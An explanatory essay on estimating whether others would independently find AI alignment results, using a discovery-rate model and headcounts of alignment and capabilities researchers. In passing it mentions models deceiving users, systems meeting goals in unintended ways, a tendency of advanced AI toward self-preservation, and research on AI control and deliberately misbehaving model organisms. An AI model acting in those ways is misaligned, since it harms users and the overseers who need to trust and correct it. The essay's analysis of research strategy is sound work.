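# Counting capabilities researchers as potential discoverers of alignment results

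## Why the count of possible discoverers matters

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make those systems able to do more, such as write better programs, solve harder problems or run at lower cost. Many people do both, so the labels here refer to a person's main work. A safety result is a specific method, finding or argument that helps make AI systems safe. Examples would be a training technique that stops a model from deceiving its users, or a proof that some test for deception cannot work.

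Anyone deciding whether to work on alignment, or whom to fund in the field, has reason to ask whether and when others would find the same results. If a researcher finds a result in March that someone else would have found in June, the researcher's contribution was to make it available three months earlier. If nobody else would have found it for twenty years, the contribution was far larger. The replaceability of a result is the probability that someone else would have found it before a stated deadline if its finder had not.

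How replaceable an alignment researcher seems depends heavily on who counts as a possible discoverer of the same result. The researcher looks hard to replace if only the roughly 600 people working on alignment count, since they are spread over many problems, but easy to replace if the tens of thousands of people who do AI research all count. The number of people isn't enough to settle which impression is right, because most of those tens of thousands would never work on the problem, while a few might solve it in a month.

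### Multiples and singletons

The usual evidence that someone else would have found a result anyway comes from the history of science. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus. Telephone designs by Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray reached the patent office within hours of each other in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases multiples in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963); a discovery that only one person or group makes is a singleton. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 multiples in 1922. Merton built on their work, and his 1961 collection contained 261, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025).

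In a 1961 passage quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the ones that look like singletons. As evidence, he cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. He also pointed out that scientists hide early work, rush into print and quarrel over who was first. On this argument, which the reviewer John Hedley Brooke ranked among Merton's more plausible ones, a singleton is a multiple that the first finder cut short by publishing. The argument is good evidence about crowded fields but weaker evidence about neglected ones, where there may be no race to publish.

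Merton wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians see the people who solved a problem and usually miss those who worked on it and failed, so they do not know how many scientists, of what competence, must focus on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of grants on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Any estimate of replaceability therefore has to specify how many researchers are working on the problem, how competent and focused they are, and how much time they have.

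In *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of summaries of his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes his attempts to explain independent discoveries of the same thing, called multiples, by probability instead of inevitability. In 1978 he took the lists of multiples from Merton and from Ogburn and Thomas and counted how many discoveries had two independent finders, how many had three, and so on. A Poisson distribution reproduced almost all of the variation. This distribution arises when an event has many separate opportunities to happen, each with a small chance, as with the number of phone calls reaching a switchboard in a minute. In a larger study in 1979, covering 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared ripeness of the times, genius and chance as explanations. The data supported chance most, followed by ripeness of the times.

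A Poisson distribution also gives the probability that nobody makes a discovery. Simonton called these missed discoveries nulltons. In a 1986 analysis, he put their probability at over a third and concluded that multiples are rarer than either singletons or nulltons. This fits a Poisson distribution with an average of one discovery per opportunity, in which 37% of opportunities go to nobody, 37% to exactly one finder and 26% to two or more. If that average held for the people left after removing the actual finder, replaceability would be about 63%, so someone else would probably, but not certainly, have made the discovery.

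The 63% figure is unreliable. A list of multiples contains only things that at least two people found, so the share that nobody found (the nulltons) has to be extrapolated from the distribution of the rest. Simonton ran six computer simulations, adding complications such as researchers hearing of one another's successes and failures. All six gave the same distribution of double, triple and higher multiples, but they gave different frequencies of nulltons. The historical lists are therefore consistent with several different rates of missed discoveries, and replaceability depends on that rate.

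Studies that start from all discoveries, not just famous coincidences, find much lower rates of independent discovery. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already lost one on their current project. Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a central databank records nearly every finished protein model, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. US patent disputes between 1998 and 2014 imply a rate of about 0.02%.

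Potter, by contrast, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found some kind of multiple effort behind 105 of them, with 72 cases of multiple successes or near-successes. Potter suspects the gap arises because a list of historic inventions is a list of important problems, which attract more people. The protein data support this explanation. Proteins whose features predicted many citations attracted more groups, and the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. No single historical rate can therefore simply be applied to a safety result, because the rate depends on how many people would be looking for it.

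### The discovery rate

A small model makes that dependence explicit. Suppose the actual finder has not found the result, and other people would find it independently at an average rate of λ (lambda) times a year. Cut the T years before the deadline into n short intervals. The chance of a discovery in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of none is 1 − λT/n. If the intervals are independent, the chance of none in all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one discovery is whatever remains:

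replaceability = 1 − exp(−λT)

The expected delay is the average wait for the first discovery. The probability that the result is still missing at time t is exp(−λt), and the area under that curve is the expected delay, 1/λ. If the rate λ is 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years.

When searchers work independently their rates add. Let r be the yearly rate for one typical alignment researcher, who by definition has a weight of 1. A person with weight w then contributes r × w, and a population of N such people contributes r × N × w. Summing over the populations gives

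λ = r × Σ(Nᵢwᵢ)

The sum Σ(Nᵢwᵢ) is the effective number of searchers: each headcount, marked down (or up) to its equivalent in typical alignment researchers.

Clancy applies the same model in yearly steps. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy offers as a possible figure for important work, it falls to 12%. In the notation above, that 12% is exp(−λ × 20) with a λ of about 0.105.

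In an example with invented numbers, a field has 100 specialists, each with a weight of 1, and a neighbouring field has 5,000 outsiders. If r is 0.001, the specialists alone would find the result at a rate of 0.1 a year. With a deadline of five years, the chance of finding the result in time then depends only on the weight of each outsider.

| Weight of each outsider | Effective searchers | Rate λ per year | Chance within 5 years | Expected delay |
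|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 39% | 10 years |
| 0.001 | 105 | 0.105 | 41% | 9.5 years |
| 0.01 | 150 | 0.15 | 53% | 6.7 years |
| 0.1 | 600 | 0.6 | 95% | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 5,100 | 5.1 | over 99% | 10 weeks |

In the top row only specialists count, and in the bottom row every researcher counts equally. Outsiders contribute as much as all the specialists combined once their weight reaches 100/5,000, or 0.02, so even a small weight can double the rate. While λT is small, doubling the effective number of searchers nearly doubles the probability of meeting the deadline. Once λT passes about 3, more searchers shorten the delay but barely change that probability.

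### Weight as attention times skill

A searcher's expected yield is the hours they spend on the problem multiplied by their yield per hour. Weight likewise combines attention and skill. Attention is the share of working time a person would give to the problem if the result were still missing. Skill is how likely an hour of that attention is to produce the result, compared with an hour from a typical alignment researcher. Suppose a typical alignment researcher would spend 100 hours a year on the problem, and the average outsider would spend two and be half as productive per hour. The outsider's relative attention is 0.02, their skill is 0.5 and their weight is 0.01, as in the middle row of the table.

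That average can hide a very uneven population. Five thousand outsiders with a weight of 0.01 each come to fifty effective searchers, and so do five thousand outsiders of whom fifty have a weight of 1 and the rest never look at the problem. The second case is probably more realistic. If the few who would look are also the most able, multiplying the population's average attention by its average skill underestimates the total. It is safer to estimate weights for subgroups and then add them up.

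Weights can also exceed 1. Merton described the scientific genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries, but only collectively. In the model, such a person might have a weight of 20. Leaving them out of the search would remove twenty effective searchers, which matters a good deal in a field of a hundred.

The phrase "if the result were still missing" is needed because what people work on now can be a misleading guide to what they would work on without the result. Clancy points out that once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it again hear about it and work on something else. Nobody is now trying to discover calculus, but we can't infer from this how many people would be trying had Newton and Leibniz both died young. If a gap got in the way of a product, people might spend far more hours on it than anyone spends on the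 subject today, but they would spend none on a gap that nobody noticed. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter's list is weak evidence against that worry, since it includes some inventions of this kind and multiples are still common on it, though Potter did not separate these inventions from the rest.

The estimate of attention should already account for incentives, because salary, promotion, product needs, the hope of citations and worry about the outcome all change how many hours a person gives to a problem. Weak incentives are the reason capabilities researchers would spend little time on a safety problem, so adding a third discount for them, after those for attention and skill, counts them twice. In the example, an extra factor of one tenth for weak incentives would cut the outsiders from fifty effective searchers to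 five and the five-year probability from 53% to 41%, though no new fact supports the change. If weak motivation also made each hour less productive, that loss would be counted once, in the estimate of skill.

### Where independence and a constant rate fail

The derivation assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently of one another and that the rate stays the same until the deadline, but neither assumption is quite true.

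Researchers who never meet can still share textbooks, tools and blind spots, which can make them all fail together. Ulkar Aghayeva argues in *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (Measure for Measure, 2024) that multiples do not settle whether a discovery was inevitable, because researchers with the same background knowledge explore the same branch of possible theories. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem is tractable with current ideas, and λ is equally likely to be 0.28 or 0.02. The average is 0.15, as in the middle row of the table, but the chance of a discovery within five years is 42% rather than 53%, and the expected delay is about 27 years rather than 6.7. Correlated failure always lowers the chance and lengthens the expected delay, so putting a best-guess average rate into the formula overstates replaceability. News of a success is less of a problem, because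 replaceability depends only on the first discovery by someone else.

The rate can rise or fall over time. Clancy notes that a missed discovery may become easier as knowledge fills in around it, or less likely as the field moves on. Separated research communities give some evidence that the chance can fall this way. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides lost much of their access to each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers grew steadily less alike until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he found in 1990 that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

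If the rate changes over time, the sum of the rate over the years to the deadline replaces λT. For example, if λ starts at 0.15 and doubles every two years because the number of searchers is growing or their tools are improving, the chance of a discovery within five years is 87%, compared with 53% if λ stays at 0.15.

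## Specifying the result, the deadline and what is removed

Before counting researchers, anyone estimating the discovery rate has to decide how broadly to describe the result, when it has to be found, and who or what to remove from the imagined world. Each decision changes who counts as a potential discoverer.

### How broadly to describe the result

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. That works well for games with a score, but it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned the reward from people's judgments instead. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served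 as the reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

If the result is described as "learning a reward from human judgments", others had already found it. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work and write that researchers had considered the basic approach before. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, lists papers from 2014 and 2016 on learning a reward from preferences in particular. Under this description, the possible discoverers include anyone in robotics or reinforcement learning who wanted a person to train a machine, and the chance that someone else would have found the result is 100%.

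"Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons with deep networks" is narrower, and close to what the authors present as new. The most similar earlier method worked on small problems, such as controlling something with four degrees of freedom, and its designers chose the reward's features by hand. The 2017 method worked for Atari games and for simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, without hand-chosen features. To find this result, someone would need experience with deep reinforcement learning and enough computing power, which rules out some of the people who had worked on human feedback before.

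"Using that to train a chatbot" is narrower still. The finder also needs a capable language model and money to pay people to compare its answers, so most candidates work at large companies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) cites several groups that later learned rewards from comparisons, including teams led by Long Ouyang at OpenAI, Yuntao Bai at Anthropic and Amelia Glaese at DeepMind. Because these teams could build on the 2017 paper, their work is evidence that companies wanted the method once it existed, but not that they would have found it without that paper.

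Anyone who trains a chatbot this way has also learned a reward from human judgments, so describing the result in more detail can only lower the probability that someone achieves it by a given date. But the remaining candidates may have a stronger motive to achieve it. A product team, for example, has a strong reason to improve a chatbot and little reason to study human feedback in general.

The description should include only what made the result useful for safety. A method that used ten-second clips would surely count as the same result. A method that asked people to compare whole attempts at a task, as the earlier one did, is a harder case, because short clips greatly reduced the effort each comparison took. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Substitutes also matter. A system can learn by imitating people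 unless they can't demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and an inhuman shape. But people can write good answers for a chatbot to imitate. If imitation would have made chatbots nearly as safe, losing the comparison method would have mattered little, even if nobody else had ever found it.

### Finding a result and getting it used

A safety result protects people only once those who build AI systems use it. Usually the finder must first recognize that the result is relevant to safety, tell others about it and persuade someone to adopt it. A capabilities researcher may find a result without doing any of these things.

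Something similar happened with a central problem in AI safety, which is that a system may satisfy a goal as written but not as intended. Researchers in digital evolution breed computer programs by keeping those that score best on some measure, and the programs often score well in ways nobody wanted. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked the field for stories of surprising results, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Some concerned badly specified goals, while others concerned software bugs or unexpectedly good solutions. Most such stories had never appeared in print, because researchers had tended to treat the surprises as obstacles to fix and then retell as funny stories at conferences. Whether these researchers had found the safety result again depends on how the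 result is described. Many had seen an instance of the problem, but that is less than finding that strong optimization tends to exploit errors in a goal.

Many AI experts also lack the background to connect their work to open safety problems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. Of these, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so unfamiliarity may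 be even more common among AI researchers generally. But someone can understand a problem without knowing the alignment field's name for it.

Even a published result can go unused. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were neglected for decades, until several other scientists rediscovered them. A commenter on the forum post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* doubts that Mendel's work had much impact of its own, although nobody else was close to discovering the laws at the time.

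In the model, losses at these later steps lower the rate. Suppose others would find a result at a rate of 0.5 a year, half of the finders would recognize its bearing on safety, 80% of those would publish, and developers would adopt half of what they published. Developers would then adopt one finding in five, at a rate of 0.1 a year. Within five years there is a 92% chance that someone finds the result, but only a 39% chance that someone finds it and developers adopt it. Taking a fifth of 92% gives 18%, which is too low because a later finding may lead to adoption even if the first does not.

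Some results can skip steps. A company may adopt a method because it improves a product, without anyone there thinking about safety or publishing the method. Only that company's systems then become safer.

### The deadline

A result counts as not found if it arrives after the system it was meant to make safe. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, getting an answer earlier matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but can matter a great deal for questions about AI safety.

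The deadline for finding a result comes before the system is built, because developers need time to test a method and build it into training. If the system is three years away and this work takes a year, others have only two years to find the result. At a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, their chance of finding it falls from 26% over three years to 18% over two. The deadline is earlier still for a result that further research has to build on. The philosopher Toby Ord lists this "serial depth" among the reasons the value of work on existential risk depends on its timing.

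Nobody knows when the systems that matter most will arrive. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that there is too little evidence to say when AI will transform the world. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he thought such AI was likely a decade away. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that someone else finds a result is 26% within three years, 63% within ten and almost 100% within a hundred.

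With a deadline this uncertain, it is better to average the chance of discovery over the possible dates than to calculate it from the average date. If the deadline is equally likely to be three or twenty years away, the average chance at that rate is 56%. Using the average deadline of 11.5 years would give 68%.

The chance of meeting the deadline and the expected delay can rank two results differently. If discovery rates are constant and both results have the same deadline, the rankings agree, because a higher rate improves both measures. But suppose the rates are constant and the deadlines differ. Others would take two years on average to find the first result, which is needed for a system one year away. They would take eight years on average to find the second, which is needed for a system twenty years away. The first has a 39% chance of arriving on time, and the second has a 92% chance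 despite its longer expected delay.

The rankings can also differ under a single deadline if a rate is uncertain. Suppose a puzzle is probably easy but may need an idea that nobody is close to. There is an 80% chance that others would solve it at a rate of 1 a year and a 20% chance that the rate is 0.01 a year. Compare it with a steady problem, which others would solve at a known rate of 0.2 a year. Both solutions are due in five years.

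| | Chance within 5 years | Expected delay | Part of the delay before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 80% | 21 years | 1.8 years |
| Steady problem | 63% | 5 years | 3.2 years |

Nearly all of the puzzle's 21 years come from the unlucky case, where others would take a century on average, most of it after the deadline. The chance of meeting the deadline is the better measure if one particular system needs the result. The delay matters more if the result does some good every year, for example by reducing harm from chatbots already in use. If the result is useless after the deadline, though, only the delay before it counts.

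### Removing a paper, a researcher or the field

Removing a paper means imagining that its authors spent those months on something else. Their colleagues, their earlier writing and the organizations that employed them remain. Removing a researcher also removes their other work and whatever they taught or persuaded others to do, but someone else may fill the job. Removing only one of the 2017 paper's six authors leaves five people who might have done the project anyway. *Superintelligence 29* describes replaceability as this kind of rearrangement: when one person solves a problem, whoever would eventually have solved it does something else, which yet another person might have done.

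Neither change usually has much effect on what the rest of the world pays attention to, but removing the whole alignment field does. In the invented example with 100 specialists and 5,000 outsiders, each outsider with a weight of 0.01, removing one specialist leaves 149 effective searchers, and the chance of a discovery within five years stays at 53%. Removing all the specialists leaves 50 effective searchers and lowers the chance to 22%. Individual specialists can therefore be easy to replace even though the whole group is not.

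Even the 22% is too high if the outsiders' interest depends on the specialists. Capabilities researchers learn about safety problems partly from alignment researchers' papers and colleagues who work on alignment. If half of the outsiders' attention comes from such contact, the outsiders' weight falls to 0.005 and the chance to 12%. On the other hand, some of the missing specialists would have worked on capabilities instead and might have noticed the problem there.

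People disagree about how much interest would survive. A 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong describes an imagined history without an early safety movement, in which Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never drew attention to the dangers of advanced AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, and language models do not reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, until 2025. Companies treat failures as faults to patch. By 2026 researchers have studied training on human preferences in business software and found that it reduces customer complaints. Someone has published a list of systems that met their goals in unintended ways, but engineers treat the entries as bugs. A few laboratories start to study how to give systems robust objectives, because misbehaving models cost them money. In this story, capabilities researchers find several alignment results, but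 later than in reality, and few of them see a general problem.

The essay's author admits that the story is not evidence. One reader guesses that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind, because philosophy classes, science fiction and forecasters had already made thinking machines a familiar idea. The author replies that companies founded with safety in mind have behaved very differently from the others, and that a technology can stall for decades, as solar power did. In a separate discussion, *evalu's Shortform* imagines that people would still have taken up AI safety but drifted in unproductive directions. A commenter there suspects that the work would have stayed limited to product safety. Another reply warns that members of subcultures commonly think of their group as particularly virtuous, so they should discount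 such intuitions.

That warning applies to most of this debate, since many participants belong to the community whose influence they are judging. Still, even the reader who expected a similar world thought there would be less work on alignment. There is therefore little support for assuming that capabilities researchers would be as interested in alignment as they are now, though how much less interested they would be remains a guess.

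The essay also imagines removing three leading AI companies. This is a much bigger change than removing alignment researchers, and it would delay AI, giving everyone more time to find safety results. In the example with a 12% chance in five years, extending the deadline by three years raises the chance to 18%. Anyone who imagines removing the field must therefore say whether the deadline also changes.

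For a decision about one career or grant, the relevant counterfactual removes one person or one project. Removing the whole field helps assess whether the field was worth building.

### A template for the question

A complete question has this form: If [a paper, a person or the field] had been missing and [specified conditions] had stayed the same, what is the probability that someone else would have [found, published or put into use] [the result, including any substitutes that count] by [the deadline]?

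In one version of the question for the 2017 paper, its six authors work on other things and the rest of the alignment field does not change. What is the probability that, by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, someone else has published a working method for using deep networks to learn a reward from people's comparisons?

The count starts in June 2017, when the paper appeared, so the others have about five and a half years.

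| Part of the question | Choice in the example | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Learning from comparisons with deep networks | With any learning from human judgments, others had already succeeded |
| Stage | Published | With use in a chatbot, the candidates also need a language model and paid raters |
| Deadline | November 2022 | With a deadline in 2019, only people ready to start almost at once matter |
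| Removal | The six authors' project | With the whole field gone, capabilities researchers' attention needs a new estimate, and ChatGPT's date may move |

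## Counting alignment and capabilities researchers

The formula for the discovery rate multiplies the number of people in each population by a weight, so it requires headcounts. The smallest population is people who work on alignment full time. A wider one includes everyone who publishes papers on AI safety. A still wider one adds researchers in neighbouring subjects such as robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The widest includes all researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The estimates range from about 600 people to more than 50,000.

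### Dedicated alignment researchers

The most detailed count of the alignment field, made organization by organization, lists 70 groups doing technical safety research in 2025, with about 600 full-time equivalents. Two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. About 500 more work on policy, governance and advocacy. They are unlikely to find a technical result, so the count can exclude them unless the result is something like a proposal for regulation. An earlier count using a similar method gave about 300 technical researchers for 2022, with a range of 99 to 558. Other estimates for 2022 ranged from about 100 to 300.

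The 2025 list came from web searches, some of them run by an AI research tool. The compiler then guessed how many people in each group worked on safety from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses were 50 for the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

Some entries are wrong. One group appears twice, with 10 people and with 40. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member put the number at about 18. A bigger problem is that the list misses many people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organizations, especially universities. China is almost absent, with one technical group of 10 people at Peking University. Yet Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that 41% of leading AI researchers worked in China in 2025, based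 on a sample of authors at NeurIPS, one of the three main machine-learning conferences. Researchers in China may be less likely than others to work on safety, but the difference is probably too small to explain so low a count.

The apparent doubling between 2022 and 2025 mixes growth with changes in method. The 2022 figure included 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as students and independent researchers, and the 2025 list has no such category. Without those 80, the count rose from roughly 200 to 600, which suggests faster growth. But the newer list also includes groups that existed in 2022 and were missing from the older one, which suggests slower growth. The newer estimate for 2016 is over 100 people, up from under 50 in the older one. Part of that increase is an artefact of the newer model, which assigns each organization its present staff from the year it was founded. The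 rest comes from people the first search missed. If another search found as many again, the true figure for 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200.

At the large companies, the definition of safety work affects the count more than any missing organization does. The figure of 15 for OpenAI fits a narrow definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and that only about 16 remained.

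A looser definition gives a much higher count. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes the column, gives the total as about 373 full-time people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 list has 85 people at the first three companies and no entry for xAI. Replacing those 85 with 373 would raise the total for the whole field from about 600 to about 890.

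Some of the extra people probably do work that has little to do with alignment. Employers use "AI safety" for jobs as different as technical research and child-protection policy, and hiring a policy analyst doesn't add anyone who might find a new training method. The broad category is growing fast. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive said AI safety vacancies had risen 91% in twelve months.

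Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the field kept doubling every three years, which is growth of 26% a year, it would have about 760 people by now. It may have grown faster, because 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in the field. At that rate across all the fellowships, 1,600 to 2,000 of the 2026 graduates would join the field, more than twice the estimated 760 people already in it.

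That is unlikely. MATS is unusually selective, some people take more than one fellowship, and employers have few senior researchers to supervise beginners. But fellows also do research during their fellowships. If 2,250 people each worked full time for three months, they would put in about 560 researcher-years, nearly the yearly total for everyone on the 2025 list. Most of them are beginners, so they would get less done than typical alignment researchers would in the same time.

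### Everyone who publishes safety papers

Counting papers avoids relying on what organizations call themselves. The three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted all of them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

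| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The borders between the classes are fuzzy, and an abstract can exaggerate how much a paper has to do with safety. But even if all nine papers in the 2019 row were mistakes, the model would have included only 0.3% of the papers that didn't belong. At the same error rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers in 2026 would be mistakes. Errors may be more common in 2026, since authors have more reason to mention safety than they did in 2019, but they would have to be far more common to explain the rise.

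A further check searched the full texts for ties to known safety organizations, training programmes and funders in the author affiliations or acknowledgements. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text (16%) did. The share fell even though the number of papers with a tie grew thirtyfold, because the number without one grew from 4 to 804.

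The 16% is a lower bound. The search used a fixed list of organizations and checked only first-page affiliations and the opening part of the acknowledgements, so it would miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. It probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations it was looking for. If it missed the same fraction of all ties, the true number is about 167 and the share is between 17% and 18%. Ties to organizations not on the list are harder to estimate, but it would take more than 300 of them to bring the share back to half.

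The other 84% shouldn't all be attributed to capabilities researchers, because a professor who studies only alignment on a government grant may have no tie to any listed organization. A capabilities researcher can also create a tie by helping with a single safety paper while working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are all on the list and have authors on 107, 74 and 51 of the safety papers across all years. The figures do support the conclusion that most safety papers at these conferences now come from people whom a list of safety organizations would miss, so 600 is too low a count of the people already looking for the kind of result that conferences publish.

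For other kinds of result it may be about right. Dedicated groups put much of their work into reports, preprints and forum posts, none of which appear in these numbers. The papers are also spread very unevenly across subjects. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers and alignment training for 457. Only nine are about AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers, and only five are about model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A hundredfold rise in safety papers is therefore weak evidence that someone else would have found a new control technique.

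NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, and Carnegie Endowment gives the total number of authors as 25,677, or about 4.4 per paper. At the same ratio, the 999 safety papers of 2026 have about 4,400 authors. This figure double-counts anyone who published at both ICLR and ICML, and it omits people who published only elsewhere or whose papers were rejected. It is also a headcount rather than a count of full-time equivalents, so a co-author who ran two experiments for a colleague's safety paper counts as much as the colleague.

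### Neighbouring subjects

Researchers in robustness and interpretability are hard to place because the safety class includes many of them, but similar work also falls under reliability and explanation. Interpretability and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, make up 41% of the safety class's papers. Whether a paper on explaining an image classifier counts as safety can depend on a sentence in its abstract. Its author may still be as well placed as someone in the safety class to find a result about the inner workings of a chatbot.

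There is no good headcount of this population. At the 2026 volume, each percentage point of accepted papers is about 120 papers, or roughly 530 authors. If neighbouring subjects take up another 10% to 20% of papers, they add between 5,000 and 11,000 people to the 4,400. The 10% to 20% is a guess, and it's the weakest number in the count. For a particular result, it is better to search for recent papers on the two or three closest subjects and count their authors instead.

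### All machine-learning researchers

The 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 are a reasonable floor for the number of active machine-learning researchers. At 4.4 authors per paper, the 11,979 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 would have about 53,000 authors, again counting twice anyone who published at both.

A count of conference authors misses many of the people who build the most advanced systems. Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of that year's 95 notable models. Research staff at secretive companies may go years without publishing a conference paper. The four companies in Olson's estimate employ more than 11,000 people, but that includes sales staff and lawyers, so that number can't simply be added to the conference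 figure.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. The same chapter of the AI Index reports about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Switzerland and Singapore, and about 22 in Italy. Switzerland has about 9 million people and Italy 59 million, so by Stanford HAI's measure the two countries together have about 23,000, nearly as many as NeurIPS drew from the whole world. A figure of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers has circulated since 2022 and presumably rests on a similarly broad definition, though few of the people these definitions include help improve the most advanced systems.

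The broadest careful count, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the number of AI development workers in the United States at about 519,000 as of March 2026. CSET trained a classifier to identify job postings for roles that contribute directly to designing, training, adapting or deploying AI systems, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs. The definition excludes people who merely use AI tools at work, but it includes a great many engineers who do no research.

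Who to count depends on the result. An engineer who maintains a company's chatbot could well find a practical way to stop it inventing refund policies, so the half-million is relevant for that kind of fix. The same engineer is very unlikely to prove a theorem about deceptive models, and even the conference authors are too broad a group for that. Any headcount also understates the search effort, because AI agents now do part of the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

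### Counting each person once

One person may work on both alignment and capabilities, and companies keep changing how they separate the two. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Gizmodo noted that she was already the company's head of alignment. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said he wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

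The Next Web counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. OpenAI had also closed three teams with safety or alignment duties since May 2024, most recently its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August the teams responsible for aligning its most powerful models were still reorganizing, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A count of researchers by team name would have changed abruptly each time, whether or not anyone's daily work did.

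Departures cause a similar problem. Lilian Weng, who once ran OpenAI's safety systems team, left for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that builds AI models. Weng is no longer counted among OpenAI's safety staff but could still find a safety result.

To avoid double counting, each person is counted in only one population, based on what they spent most of the past year on, not their team's name. People whom the question removes, such as those who wrote the missing paper, are excluded before the count begins. For nested populations, this means adding only the people in each group who are not already in a smaller one. The table uses a ratio of 4.4 authors per paper throughout and a 15% share for papers in neighbouring subjects.

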